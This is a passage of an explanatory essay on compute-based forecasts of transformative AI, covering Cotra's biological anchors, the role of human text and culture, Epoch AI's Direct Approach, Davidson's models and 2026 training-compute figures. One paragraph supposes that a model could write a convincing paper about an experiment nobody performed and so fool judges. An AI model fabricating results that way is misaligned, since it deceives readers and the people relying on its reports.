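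If this is right, it is a bigger problem for the lifetime estimate than culture is. Developers can copy culture's results because people wrote them down in languages that a model can learn to read, but evolution's results are in the genome, and nobody can yet work out a learning algorithm from that. If the brain's early training matters a great deal, developers will have to repeat some of evolution's search or find a substitute for it.

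The genome can give the brain only a limited amount of information, since a good part of its 750 million bytes has to specify the rest of the body. That leaves room for settings, instincts and patterns to train on, but not for much detailed knowledge of the world.

### Short lives and small brains

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, questions whether an AI needs anything like human culture. He was commenting on a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which creatures can learn by themselves or copy others, and larger brains hold more knowledge but need more food. Under some conditions, the creatures come to rely heavily on copying and develop cumulative culture.

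Shah thinks copying is worthwhile in this model because enlarging a brain takes a lot of resources and lives are short. He illustrates this with simple algebra. Suppose there are N pieces of knowledge to discover, and one mind needs an amount K of resources to discover one piece. If the resources needed rise with the square of what a single brain has to discover, one brain would need K × N² to find everything. N separate brains could find one piece each, using K × N in total, and then copy the rest from one another with fairly few extra resources. With 1,000 pieces of knowledge, the lone brain needs 1,000,000K. The group needs 1,000K for discovery and, if copying takes each member K to 2K, another 1,000K to 2,000K for copying.

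An AI doesn't age, and Shah assumes that the compute it needs grows only in proportion to its size. A single large model could then make all 1,000 discoveries with 1,000K of compute, without copying any from others or losing any between generations.

The assumption about resource needs may be wrong. If Cotra is right that training compute grows with the square of a model's size, an AI's resource needs rise much as the brain's do in Shah's example, and developers might also do better to divide a search among several models that share their results.

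Either way, the discoveries still take K × N compute. A long-lived AI could avoid much of the duplication and forgetting that made human culture so wasteful, but it would still need compute for every discovery it didn't get from someone else. Shah's argument shows that an AI could do without a society of its own, but not that recreating human knowledge would take little compute. He has said that he expects AI to learn from people in practice, because that lets it use what they already know.

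Short lives may make the lifetime estimate misleading in another way. Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, suggested that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year, whereas Byrnes's ratio for the engineer was 20. At the brain's rate of computation, a ratio of 300 million would put training at about 1e31 FLOP. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman's explanation for the difference is that something with a brain's capacity would ideally learn for millions of years, but our ancestors died of other causes long before then.

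Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it explains most of the gap. He notes that people's skills tend to level off well within a lifetime, and he doesn't think the brain has enough memory to make use of so much experience. Even if Shulman is right, a brain reaches human ability after a few decades, so millions of years of experience might make the best use of such a brain without being necessary to match a person.

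### What text leaves out

A child inherits culture by reading, watching, practising and being corrected. Training a model only on text leaves out some of this, and some of the missing parts would add more computation than others.

Demonstration carries much more information than prose. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, the long reply to Pope, calls watching and imitating a parent a high-throughput channel and recommends estimating its capacity. A person reads roughly four words a second, which is around 50 bits, while ordinary compressed video runs at about a million bits a second. Most of those million bits describe irrelevant details such as the background, but a few seconds of film can still show how to hold a chisel better than a page of text can.

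Learning from video needn't raise the lifetime estimate, because the 1e24 FLOP already includes everything a child's brain does with what it sees and hears. But a model trained only on text would need more compute to learn from video too. If it needed a hundred lifetimes of video, as GPT-3 needed about a hundred lifetimes of reading, the video training would take about 1e26 FLOP at the brain's rate.

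Correction is harder to record in advance because a teacher has to respond to each learner's own mistakes. Cotra sketched a way to supply it for a model that answers customers' phone calls. Developers would train the model on ordinary text, then on transcripts of real calls, and then on people's ratings of its own attempts. Human raters would add wages rather than computation, while an AI rater of the same size as the model, running for as long, would double the computation.

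Practice matters most for physical work such as tying knots, gluing and folding, where every piece of material is slightly different. Byrnes considers the possibility that an AI would have to spend tens of thousands of hours controlling a real robot and talking to people. At 30,000 hours, this would take nearly three and a half years if the AI couldn't combine experience from several robots, but it wouldn't increase the FLOP needed.

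He thinks this very unlikely, and expects developers to rely on books, video and virtual reality, followed by comparatively little practice in the real world. People used to the real world quickly learn to get around in virtual reality, and he expects the reverse to work too. Running a simulation as simple as Minecraft for a billion seconds would take about 5e20 FLOP, or a two-thousandth of the compute in a lifetime, but a simulation that crude may teach an AI very little about materials such as glue. A simulation that used as much compute as the brain would double the total.

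Some skills have never been written down or filmed. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how language models gather data with how scientists build knowledge. It draws on a 2014 study in which physicists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. A model can read the fringe paper, but there may be no published trace of the decision to ignore it, because scientists rarely say in print which papers they didn't think worth answering.

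A developer can sometimes get this kind of knowledge by asking experts or recording them at work, which takes little computation. If nobody will share it or can put it into words, the AI has to work it out again. Suppose a craft took the equivalent of 1,000 lifetimes to develop. Repeating all that thinking would take 1e27 FLOP, plus the materials used up in failed attempts. A few missing crafts could therefore raise the estimate more than all the missing lessons, though nobody knows how many crafts are missing or how many of them an AI would need.

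### One skilled adult or a whole civilization

People who disagree about the lifetime estimate often have different targets in mind. One target is to match a skilled adult, which means learning an existing trade well enough to do useful work and solve the occasional new problem. A person does that in about 32 years or less. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* notes that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and that even they didn't learn efficiently every minute.

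Matching a civilization's research output means doing the work of many such people at once. A million researchers working for a year would perform about 3e28 FLOP at the brain's rate, counting every hour of the year, which is more than 30,000 times the lifetime estimate. Nearly all of that compute would go to running the researchers. Human society has to educate each of them separately, but a developer can train one model and copy it.

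A commenter on Pope's essay gives an example of what trained minds can do without new data. If some mathematicians were locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics. Ten of them would perform about 3e22 FLOP in that month, a few per cent of the compute in one lifetime. But they would bring with them notation, theorems and a sense of which problems are worth trying, and ten people who had never learned to count would make much less progress in the same time.

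The lifetime estimate of 1e24 FLOP covers the learning of one adult. Smartphones and the moon landing took a civilization, so the estimate shouldn't be rejected because no individual could invent a smartphone from nothing, or accepted because humans reached the moon. Cotra's target, an AI as important as the industrial revolution, falls between what one adult and a whole civilization can do. Millions of copies of one skilled adult could probably have that much effect, so a developer might need only one lifetime's worth of training, followed by a very large amount of compute to run the copies.

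## How do forecasts account for training on human text?

Training on human text does not change the lifetime and evolution anchors. It affects Cotra's forecast only by shortening the effective horizon length in her neural-network anchors, to which she gives most of the weight.

### Cotra's training formula

For these anchors, Cotra calculates training compute as:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. Epoch AI's guide defines a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. A person reads three or four words in that time. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person goes through a thousand subjective seconds in each real second. Cotra centres her estimate of F on 1e16, ten times her figure for the brain.

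H is the effective horizon length, which is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has helped.

The model must go through K·P^α such horizons, where P is its number of parameters. Cotra fits K and α to results from existing models and gets about 1,700 and 0.8. A model with 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, would need about 6.5e14 horizons.

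She works through a smaller case, a model that can master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours of play to get good, so she sets H at one hour. For a model with 3 billion parameters, somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, the formula gives:

1e11 FLOP per subjective second × 3,600 seconds × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

At 2020 prices, that would have cost about $200 million. If the same model could get a useful signal every second, training would take 3,600 times less compute and cost less than $70,000.

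For a transformative model, Cotra thought any horizon from a second to several years was plausible, so she split the range into three parts:

| Horizon | Range of H | Middle value of H | Formula with her central inputs (FLOP) | Her median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

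Her medians for short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. This gap slightly overstates the effect of the horizon, because the middle values of H differ by only six orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's guide lists the two medians as 1e32 and 1e37, a gap of five orders of magnitude.

The long horizons come from Cotra's assumption that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person. She doubts that programmers can write such a learning procedure by hand, so training would have to produce one. A developer may have to watch two nearly identical learners for months to see which is better, much as each round of natural selection took a generation.

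### How text shortens the horizon

During pretraining, a language model gets feedback almost immediately, because the text supplies the right token after every guess. Cotra puts the horizon for writing grammatical and vaguely sensible English at close to one token, or a fraction of a second.

That token may contain a lesson that took people years to learn. The inventors of the manioc recipe had to wait years to see who fell ill, but a model trained on the recipe gets feedback before the end of the sentence. Inherited culture can therefore replace an H of years with an H of seconds.

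Several of the shortcuts Cotra lists rely on existing human knowledge, though she doesn't discuss them as culture. A developer can train a model to imitate experts' decisions in recorded transcripts, so that it doesn't have to wait to see how its own decisions turn out. People who know which actions lead to good long-term results can also reward those actions immediately. If judging work takes a much smaller model than doing it, a developer can train a judge model on a modest number of human ratings, then use it to score the larger model's attempts as often as they like.

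Explicit reasoning could also turn a decision that takes years to prove right or wrong into a series of short-horizon problems. An owner who sells a company, for example, can usually explain the choice in short steps: the offer is good because it is more than the company is worth, and the company isn't worth more because the owner doesn't know how to find more customers. A model could learn to take such steps one at a time, chain many of them together, and then learn to produce the conclusion directly.

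Some of her shortcuts don't depend on culture. A model that has learned to add numbers with up to ten digits may have found the general rule, and so may be able to add longer numbers without further training. OpenAI's Dota program had a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes. It still beat strong players because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

Culture can't explain the whole gap of six or seven orders of magnitude, because the horizon length, H, measures how soon feedback arrives, not what the model learns from it. Predicting the next frame of a film of a river has as short a horizon as predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook, but it won't teach a model chemistry. In Cotra's model, human text could reduce the compute needed by at most seven orders of magnitude, and the reduction would be that large only if short-horizon training on text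 were enough to produce the abilities that otherwise need long horizons.

### Which kind of training dominates the cost?

Most useful work mixes skills with different horizons. A novelist needs grammar, which a reader can check in every sentence, and a plot that stays consistent for 300 pages. Cotra describes three views of how these horizons average out, and they give very different average horizons for human text.

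On one view, a model that learns to predict text also learns concepts it can use for almost anything, and it needs very little extra training to reach human level on other skills. The average horizon would then stay short, and training on text would save nearly all of the six or seven orders of magnitude.

On another view, long examples account for most of the training compute, because they must make up a fixed share of the training. If 1% of the examples last a year each, the average horizon is at least three and a half days, however short the other 99% are. Training then takes about 300,000 times as much compute as it would with one-second examples. Training on text therefore reduces compute by only a factor of 100 compared with training entirely on year-long examples.

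Cotra's remaining view is that the number of examples needed falls steadily as the lessons get longer, because skills from short lessons partly carry over to longer ones. If a share q of the examples goes to one-second lessons, the same share of the remainder to ten-second lessons, and so on up to 32 years, the average lesson lasts about 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. Even when q is 0.8, the 32-year lessons account for more than half of the average, although only one example in two million is that long. A few skills that nobody can teach quickly could therefore cancel much of the reduction in compute from training on text.

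Cotra began her research leaning towards the view that long lessons dominate, but ended very uncertain. She says that differing intuitions about this seemed to explain much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to. In effect, this is also a question about how much of human ability a model can learn from human text.

### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (early 2023), Epoch AI researchers Barnett and Besiroglu asked how much compute a model would need before a skilled judge could no longer tell its writing from a human expert's. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, uses no biological quantities.

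It starts from a model's loss, which measures how surprised the model is, on average, by the next token of real text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a scaling law that predicts this loss:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A, B, α and β are constants (this α isn't Cotra's). As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Barnett and Besiroglu interpret E as the unpredictability of human writing, so the loss minus E measures how much the model's writing differs from people's.

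This gap equals the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge, so it also determines how quickly the judge can tell the model's text from human text. If the judge starts with even odds and stops at 90% confidence, the average number of tokens needed is about 1.76 divided by the gap, or 176 tokens for a gap of 0.01. In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu describes this procedure as a Turing test in which halving the gap doubles the time the judge needs.

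Human judges miss most of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a slowdown factor, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses 53, the median from a staff poll. That would raise the 176 tokens to about 9,300.

A forecaster then has to decide how long the model must go undetected. If a chess grandmaster needed 250 moves to tell a program from a human grandmaster, the program would almost always finish a game undetected, since few games last that long. For transformative AI, Epoch AI chose the task of writing scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens. Its staff gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

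The last step is to run the scaling law backwards, from the gap to the compute. The gap closes slowly, so doubling the length of the test takes about 90 times as much compute. With Epoch AI's central values for everything else, the results are:

| Tokens a human judge needs | Training compute (FLOP) | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, the low end of the range | 1e28 | 1e15 |
| 5,600, a typical paper | 9e30 | 4e16 |
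| 21,000, the middle of the range | 5e34 | 5e18 |
| 222,000, the high end of the range | 2e41 | 2e22 |

By the same calculation, a judge would catch a model trained with PaLM's 2.5e24 FLOP after about 550 tokens, or roughly a page.

Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Cotra's anchors for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. But uncertainty about the length of the test alone makes their own estimate vary by 13 orders of magnitude, roughly from the adjusted lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. The match with those anchors is a coincidence, since the calculation doesn't use estimates of computation in brains or worms, but the width of the range shows that avoiding biology didn't make the estimate precise.

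The better argument for their method is that people can test its inputs. To measure the slowdown factor, they propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to judge quickly and accurately whether a person or a model wrote it. Researchers could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare its estimate with the compute that programs needed. Cotra could not use a comparable experiment to measure how much of evolution's compute a developer has to repeat.

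Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because somebody may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than copying human reasoning almost perfectly. To get a central estimate, it moves each requirement two sevenths of the way down towards 1e25 FLOP on a log scale, which lowers the 5e34 in the table to about 1e32. Barnett, in a comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, also centred his estimate on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. With Epoch AI's assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, the interactive model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, though Epoch AI stressed that this wasn't its overall view. The model's last listed update is from March 2024.

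### Is text a record of ability?

The Direct Approach assumes that a model indistinguishable from an expert is at least as competent as the expert. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a software repository. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced it, the AI can program. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that the reverse doesn't hold, because a program may play Go superbly in a style no human would use.

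The assumption is convincing for software because the code itself is evidence of skill, and a judge can run it to see whether it works. A scientific paper, however, reports what happened in a laboratory, and a model could write a believable account of an experiment that nobody performed. A judge might never catch the fabrication without repeating the experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for judges with tools and unlimited time, but the slowdown factor in their forecast describes people reading. A model that passed the reading test could certainly write like a scientist, but it is less clear whether it could make discoveries, because a finished paper leaves out most of the failed attempts and changes of plan that led to it.

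A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that E is only the loss that one kind of model, trained in one way on one collection of text, would approach in the limit, and that another design would have a different E. If so, a model's loss could fall to E while its writing remained detectably different from people's. The commenter also noted that people are probably worse than any GPT model at predicting the next token, and asked why a low loss should indicate human-level reasoning.

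The objection about E is sound, and it could make the true compute requirement higher than the calculated one. The observation about human prediction supports the method and is a good reason to treat its estimate as an upper bound. A person can write a good chemistry paper without being able to predict the wording of anyone else's, so matching the statistics of human writing must be harder than matching one writer's skill.

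The Direct Approach has no separate term for culture because it takes culture as given. Experts write as they do because they inherited notation, methods and facts, and a model that learns to write the same way acquires whatever part of that inheritance appears in the text. A forecaster doesn't have to estimate how much evolution, earlier generations and the writer's own schooling each contributed. But the method gives no estimate for abilities that people have but don't put into words.

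### From anchors to task length

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution for the compute needed to train AGI instead of adopting the Direct Approach, and used a median of 1e36 FLOP with 2020 methods. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess was that the latter would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, and the median time to cross that gap in his simulations was about three years.

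His median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model. The difference arises because he expected companies to spend more, AI to speed up its own development, and developers to get more out of running many copies of a model. None of it comes from a new view of evolution, childhood or culture. Astral Codex Ten reports that he, like Cotra, still underestimated the growth of effective compute.

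One limitation he lists is that he modelled software and compute but not data or training environments. Human text therefore affects his model only through Cotra's horizons. He suggests that short-horizon training might be enough for 20% of tasks while the rest need long horizons. That would widen the gap between the two from four orders of magnitude to more than five, roughly the ratio of a month to ten seconds. So if people have documented some jobs much better than others, AI could automate those jobs long before the rest.

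Epoch AI's GATE model also follows Cotra's method. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, instead started its forecast from time horizons measured by the evaluator METR, as its *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Cotra's effective horizon length describes how slowly feedback arrives during training. The two may be connected, because models train mostly on tasks that give quick feedback, which could explain why they do worse on long tasks.

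In early 2025, METR found that time horizons for coding tasks were doubling about every seven months, and perhaps faster since 2024. The AI Futures Project asked forecasters what time horizon a model would need to match the best human programmers, and when models would reach it. One expert's central guess for the horizon was six weeks, with an 80% range of 16 hours to two working years. The two main forecasters' median dates for superhuman coders were October 2027 and December 2028, while a separate team's was January 2032. The AI Futures Project's model from late 2025 still extrapolates time horizons to estimate when AI could automate coding.

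Extrapolating the trend in time horizons doesn't require an estimate of the compute used by evolution, culture or a childhood, because a model's test results already reflect whatever it gained from reading human text. But the extrapolation assumes that the causes of past growth will continue. If time horizons grew partly because developers kept finding more human knowledge to train on, growth could slow when they run out, and forecasters couldn't predict that slowdown from the trend alone.

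The AI Futures Project uses evolution to explain why people handle long tasks better than AI. It credits hundreds of millions of years of seeking mates and avoiding predators, and our ability to learn from few examples. It leaves out culturally inherited methods for managing long projects, such as contracts, budgets and written plans, which would also help people with long tasks. A model can be trained on text that describes these methods.

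Researchers still use compute-based models to forecast AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the central dates from these models now fall in the 2030s. They also warned that the influential models lack independent validation, and recommended that outsiders test their core assumptions.

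### One lifetime as a benchmark

Davidson and Houlden (2025) still use the lifetime figure, but for a different purpose. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they estimate how far AI software could improve once AI systems do all the research needed to improve it. They treat the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime as a measure of how efficiently it is possible to learn. If the first AI able to automate this research takes 1e28 FLOP to train, and performs as well per FLOP as a human expert when it runs, it will have learned 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this factor between 100 and a million.

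Culture is less of a problem here than when forecasters use 1e24 FLOP as an anchor. A human expert in machine learning and an AI trained on the expert's textbooks both learn a subject that other people developed. Comparing their compute is fair as long as both learn things that people already know.

Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much learning could improve on a human's. They assume that a brain gets about a billion data points in a lifetime, one per second, and has roughly 1e14 synapses. DeepMind's scaling results suggest that a model should get about 20 tokens per parameter, and by that standard the brain is far too large for its data. They think correcting this could save a factor of 10 to 100,000. Experts also spend most of their lives on things other than their subject, which they count as another factor of 3 to 10, and better-organised lessons could add a factor of 3 to 300.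 With further gains from better learning algorithms and easier communication between AI systems, they estimate a total improvement of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude over human learning.

They come closest to counting culture when they allow for better lessons. They note that people learn much faster when an outstanding communicator organises the material, and they expect AI to prepare even better material. But they don't estimate how much human learners already benefit from the work of earlier generations. When every second of life counts as one data point, a second spent reading Newton's laws counts the same as a second spent looking at a wall. A person raised without books or teachers would have the same 1e24 FLOP and billion data points as an educated person, but would know no machine learning.

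This omission matters more as AI research moves beyond what people know. The human benchmark measures how fast someone can learn from a good record, but a software intelligence explosion would soon depend on results that nobody had recorded. A commenter on the same paper complained that it was more complex and seemed more rigorous than the evidence for its estimates justified, and singled out the section on human learning. The criticism is fair, since most of the factors are guesses. Davidson and Houlden themselves lowered the top of their range from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice.

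### How much human text is there?

Cotra, Davidson and the Direct Approach treat compute as the scarce input. None of their forecasts includes a limit on the supply of human writing, although Cotra's formula and the scaling law require more text as models grow.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and the possibility of training on the same text more than once. It projects that developers will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. The stock is a thousand times the amount of text used to train GPT-3. A person would need about 3 million years to read it, less than a millionth of the combined 3.7 trillion years that people have lived.

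With 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the whole run comes to:

6 × 1.5e13 parameters × 3e14 tokens ≈ 3e28 FLOP

That is well above the lifetime anchor's unadjusted 1e24 and slightly above its adjusted median of 1e28, but far below most of the other estimates. In the Direct Approach, a model that could pass for human over the length of a typical paper would need 4e16 tokens, more than a hundred times the stock. Even passing for human over 2,000 tokens would take about three times the stock. Under Cotra's formula, a brain-sized model with a one-second horizon would need about 3e15 tokens, ten times the stock.

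These shortfalls assume that models keep learning as inefficiently as they did when researchers fitted the scaling laws. A child learns from a billion seconds of experience, most of it without any reading, so a model that learned as efficiently as a child would have more than enough text. The stock of text limits how much compute a developer can usefully apply to training on it with current methods, but it may still be large enough to teach human-level ability.

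A developer using more than about 3e28 FLOP would have to use the excess on other media, text written by models, or practice. Practice brings back the long horizons that developers could avoid by training on human text. The AI Futures Project gives the example of training a model on a billion video games, the way it might be trained on a billion next-token predictions. Nobody has made that many games, and playing each for ten hours would take ten billion hours.

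## What does AI training since 2020 show about the two estimates?

By 2022, Google had trained PaLM with two and a half times the unadjusted lifetime estimate of 1e24 FLOP, and PaLM wasn't an AGI. No training run has used an amount of compute within ten orders of magnitude of the evolution estimate.

Those comparisons use actual FLOP, but Cotra's medians estimate the FLOP that training would have required with 2020 methods. Methods have since improved so much that one FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as hundreds or thousands did in 2020, so we need to convert the compute of recent training runs to its 2020 equivalent before comparing it with her medians.

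### How much compute the runs used

Training GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP, about a third of the computation a brain performs in one lifetime, although the model was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP. Since then the leading companies have mostly kept their training compute secret.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a rare official figure for training compute in December 2026. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP. That limit is about 330 times GPT-3's compute, or 100 lifetimes of brain computation. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the article as saying that many models used "considerably less", and adds that the total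 includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

Many people had expected bigger training runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT model used to be about a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern, but it fell short. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 1e26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger, according to a note on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025). Nearly two years later, most of those models were still below 1e26 FLOP.

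Kaplan's figure may be low for the industry, though. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure also applies to most of this year's Claude models, not all of them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more, and he supposes 3×10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0.

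The figure covers training runs and leaves out the experiments Anthropic used to learn how to train. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models experiment compute as a separate input that determines how fast algorithms improve, and better algorithms make each FLOP of training more effective. Experiments are the part of AI development most like evolution's search, so leaving them out understates the compute AI needed when we compare it with the evolution estimate of 1e41 FLOP. But even if a company used a thousand times as much compute for experiments as for one 1e26 FLOP run, the total would be about 1e29 FLOP, a trillionth of that estimate.

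### Converting to 2020-equivalent FLOP

The conversion multiplies the compute a developer actually used by the efficiency gained since 2020. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Ten now looks far too low. Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI's data, puts the gain at threefold a year, which compounds to 243 in five years. From 2020 to 2026 it gives:

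1e26 FLOP × 3⁶ = 1e26 × 729 ≈ 7e28 FLOP

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated a gain of about sixfold a year:

1e26 FLOP × 6⁶ = 1e26 × 46,656 ≈ 5e30 FLOP

The result depends heavily on the yearly rate, as two slower rates make clear:

| Efficiency gain per year | 2020-equivalent of 1e26 FLOP in 2026 | Against the lifetime median (1e28) | Against the short-horizon median (1e31) |
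|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, Cotra's forecast | 5e26 | 20 times lower | 20,000 times lower |
| 1.7-fold, image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 | 2e27 | 4 times lower | 4,000 times lower |
| Threefold | 7e28 | 7 times higher | 140 times lower |
| Sixfold | 5e30 | 500 times higher | 2 times lower |

Nesov's 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 would come to 1e31 at the sixfold rate, about the short-horizon median. These figures are far below the evolution median of 1e41. All the animals in Cotra's estimate would together perform 7e28 FLOP in two hours and 5e30 in five and a half days.

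A constant yearly rate is a simplification. METR found that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If efficiency had grown threefold a year for five years and ninefold in the sixth, the 7e28 would become 2e29, which is a small change on this scale.

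More importantly, a 2020 laboratory probably couldn't have built the same model at any price. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. As models grew, training became unstable, ran out of memory and slowed to an impractical pace, until researchers found ways around each problem. There would also have been too little text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 7e28 FLOP needs about 490 trillion tokens and a run of 5e30 FLOP needs about 4,000 trillion, but the usable stock is about 300 trillion. The 2020-equivalent figure is still useful for comparison with Cotra's medians.

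### What the models can do

METR found in November 2026 that the best public models succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this task length was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Those best models may be among the exceptions to Kaplan's 1e26, so an earlier model is better for comparison. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Nesov thinks Anthropic probably trained with less than 1e26 FLOP. The measurement is rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

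In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January prediction, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so it isn't a fair test of her prediction.

Models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons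 were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's.

At the threefold rate, developers have used seven times the lifetime anchor's median compute. Their models can often do a day's programming but haven't yet changed the world as the industrial revolution did. This is evidence against the lower half of the lifetime anchor's distribution and a little of the upper half. Cotra's distribution was wide enough that the rest is still plausible, and some of the delay may come from companies being slow to adopt AI. The evolution anchor is harder to defend as a best guess, since Cotra's point about AlphaStar applies more strongly to a model that can program.

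### Why Cotra's date was too late

Scott Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten relies on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with actual growth since 2020. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's forecast. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which would have multiplied it by about 600 over five years. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, which multiplied it by 140,000, so her forecast was too low by a factor of about 230.

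Algorithms account for most of that. Cotra expected them to improve 1.3-fold a year, but they improved threefold a year, which compounds to a 65-fold difference over five years. The remaining factor of 3.5 comes from real compute, which also grew faster than she expected, partly because companies ran training for longer.

She took her rate mainly from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2019 image classifier could match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 program, with 44 times less compute. That gives the 1.7-fold rate in the table. She then lowered it, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research suggested adjusting it upward instead. According to Astral Codex Ten, measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most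 of the savings.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. This change came from growth rates, which affect how soon developers reach an anchor but aren't evidence about which anchor is right.

Alexander seems mistaken in considering the short-horizon anchor ruled out. He reasons that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI. But Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, not the length of the tasks the model can eventually do. A model can learn from one-token predictions and then write a program that would take a person all day. Compute doesn't rule out the anchor either, since a 1e26 run reaches only half the anchor's median even with the sixfold conversion.

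### Text, algorithms or an overrated brain?

If about 1e30 2020-equivalent FLOP turns out to be enough for AGI, someone who stresses culture wouldn't be surprised, because a model trained on text starts from results that took people thousands of years to find. Pope might not be surprised either, because gradient descent learns far more from each example than natural selection does. Both accounts predict a requirement far below 1e41, so a low requirement wouldn't show which account is right.

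A third possibility is that forecasters overestimated the relevant computation in the brain. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime takes only 1e21 FLOP. Anthropic's 1e26 FLOP would then be 100,000 lifetimes instead of 100, and the models would seem to learn inefficiently even with humanity's accumulated writing as training data. Much of the brain's computation also goes into seeing and moving, which programming may hardly depend on. If a hundredth of a 1e24 FLOP lifetime served the abilities that a language model imitates, the relevant lifetime figure would be 1e22 FLOP.

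There is some direct evidence on how far text alone can take a model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists models' pretraining loss, measured before any reinforcement learning, beside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
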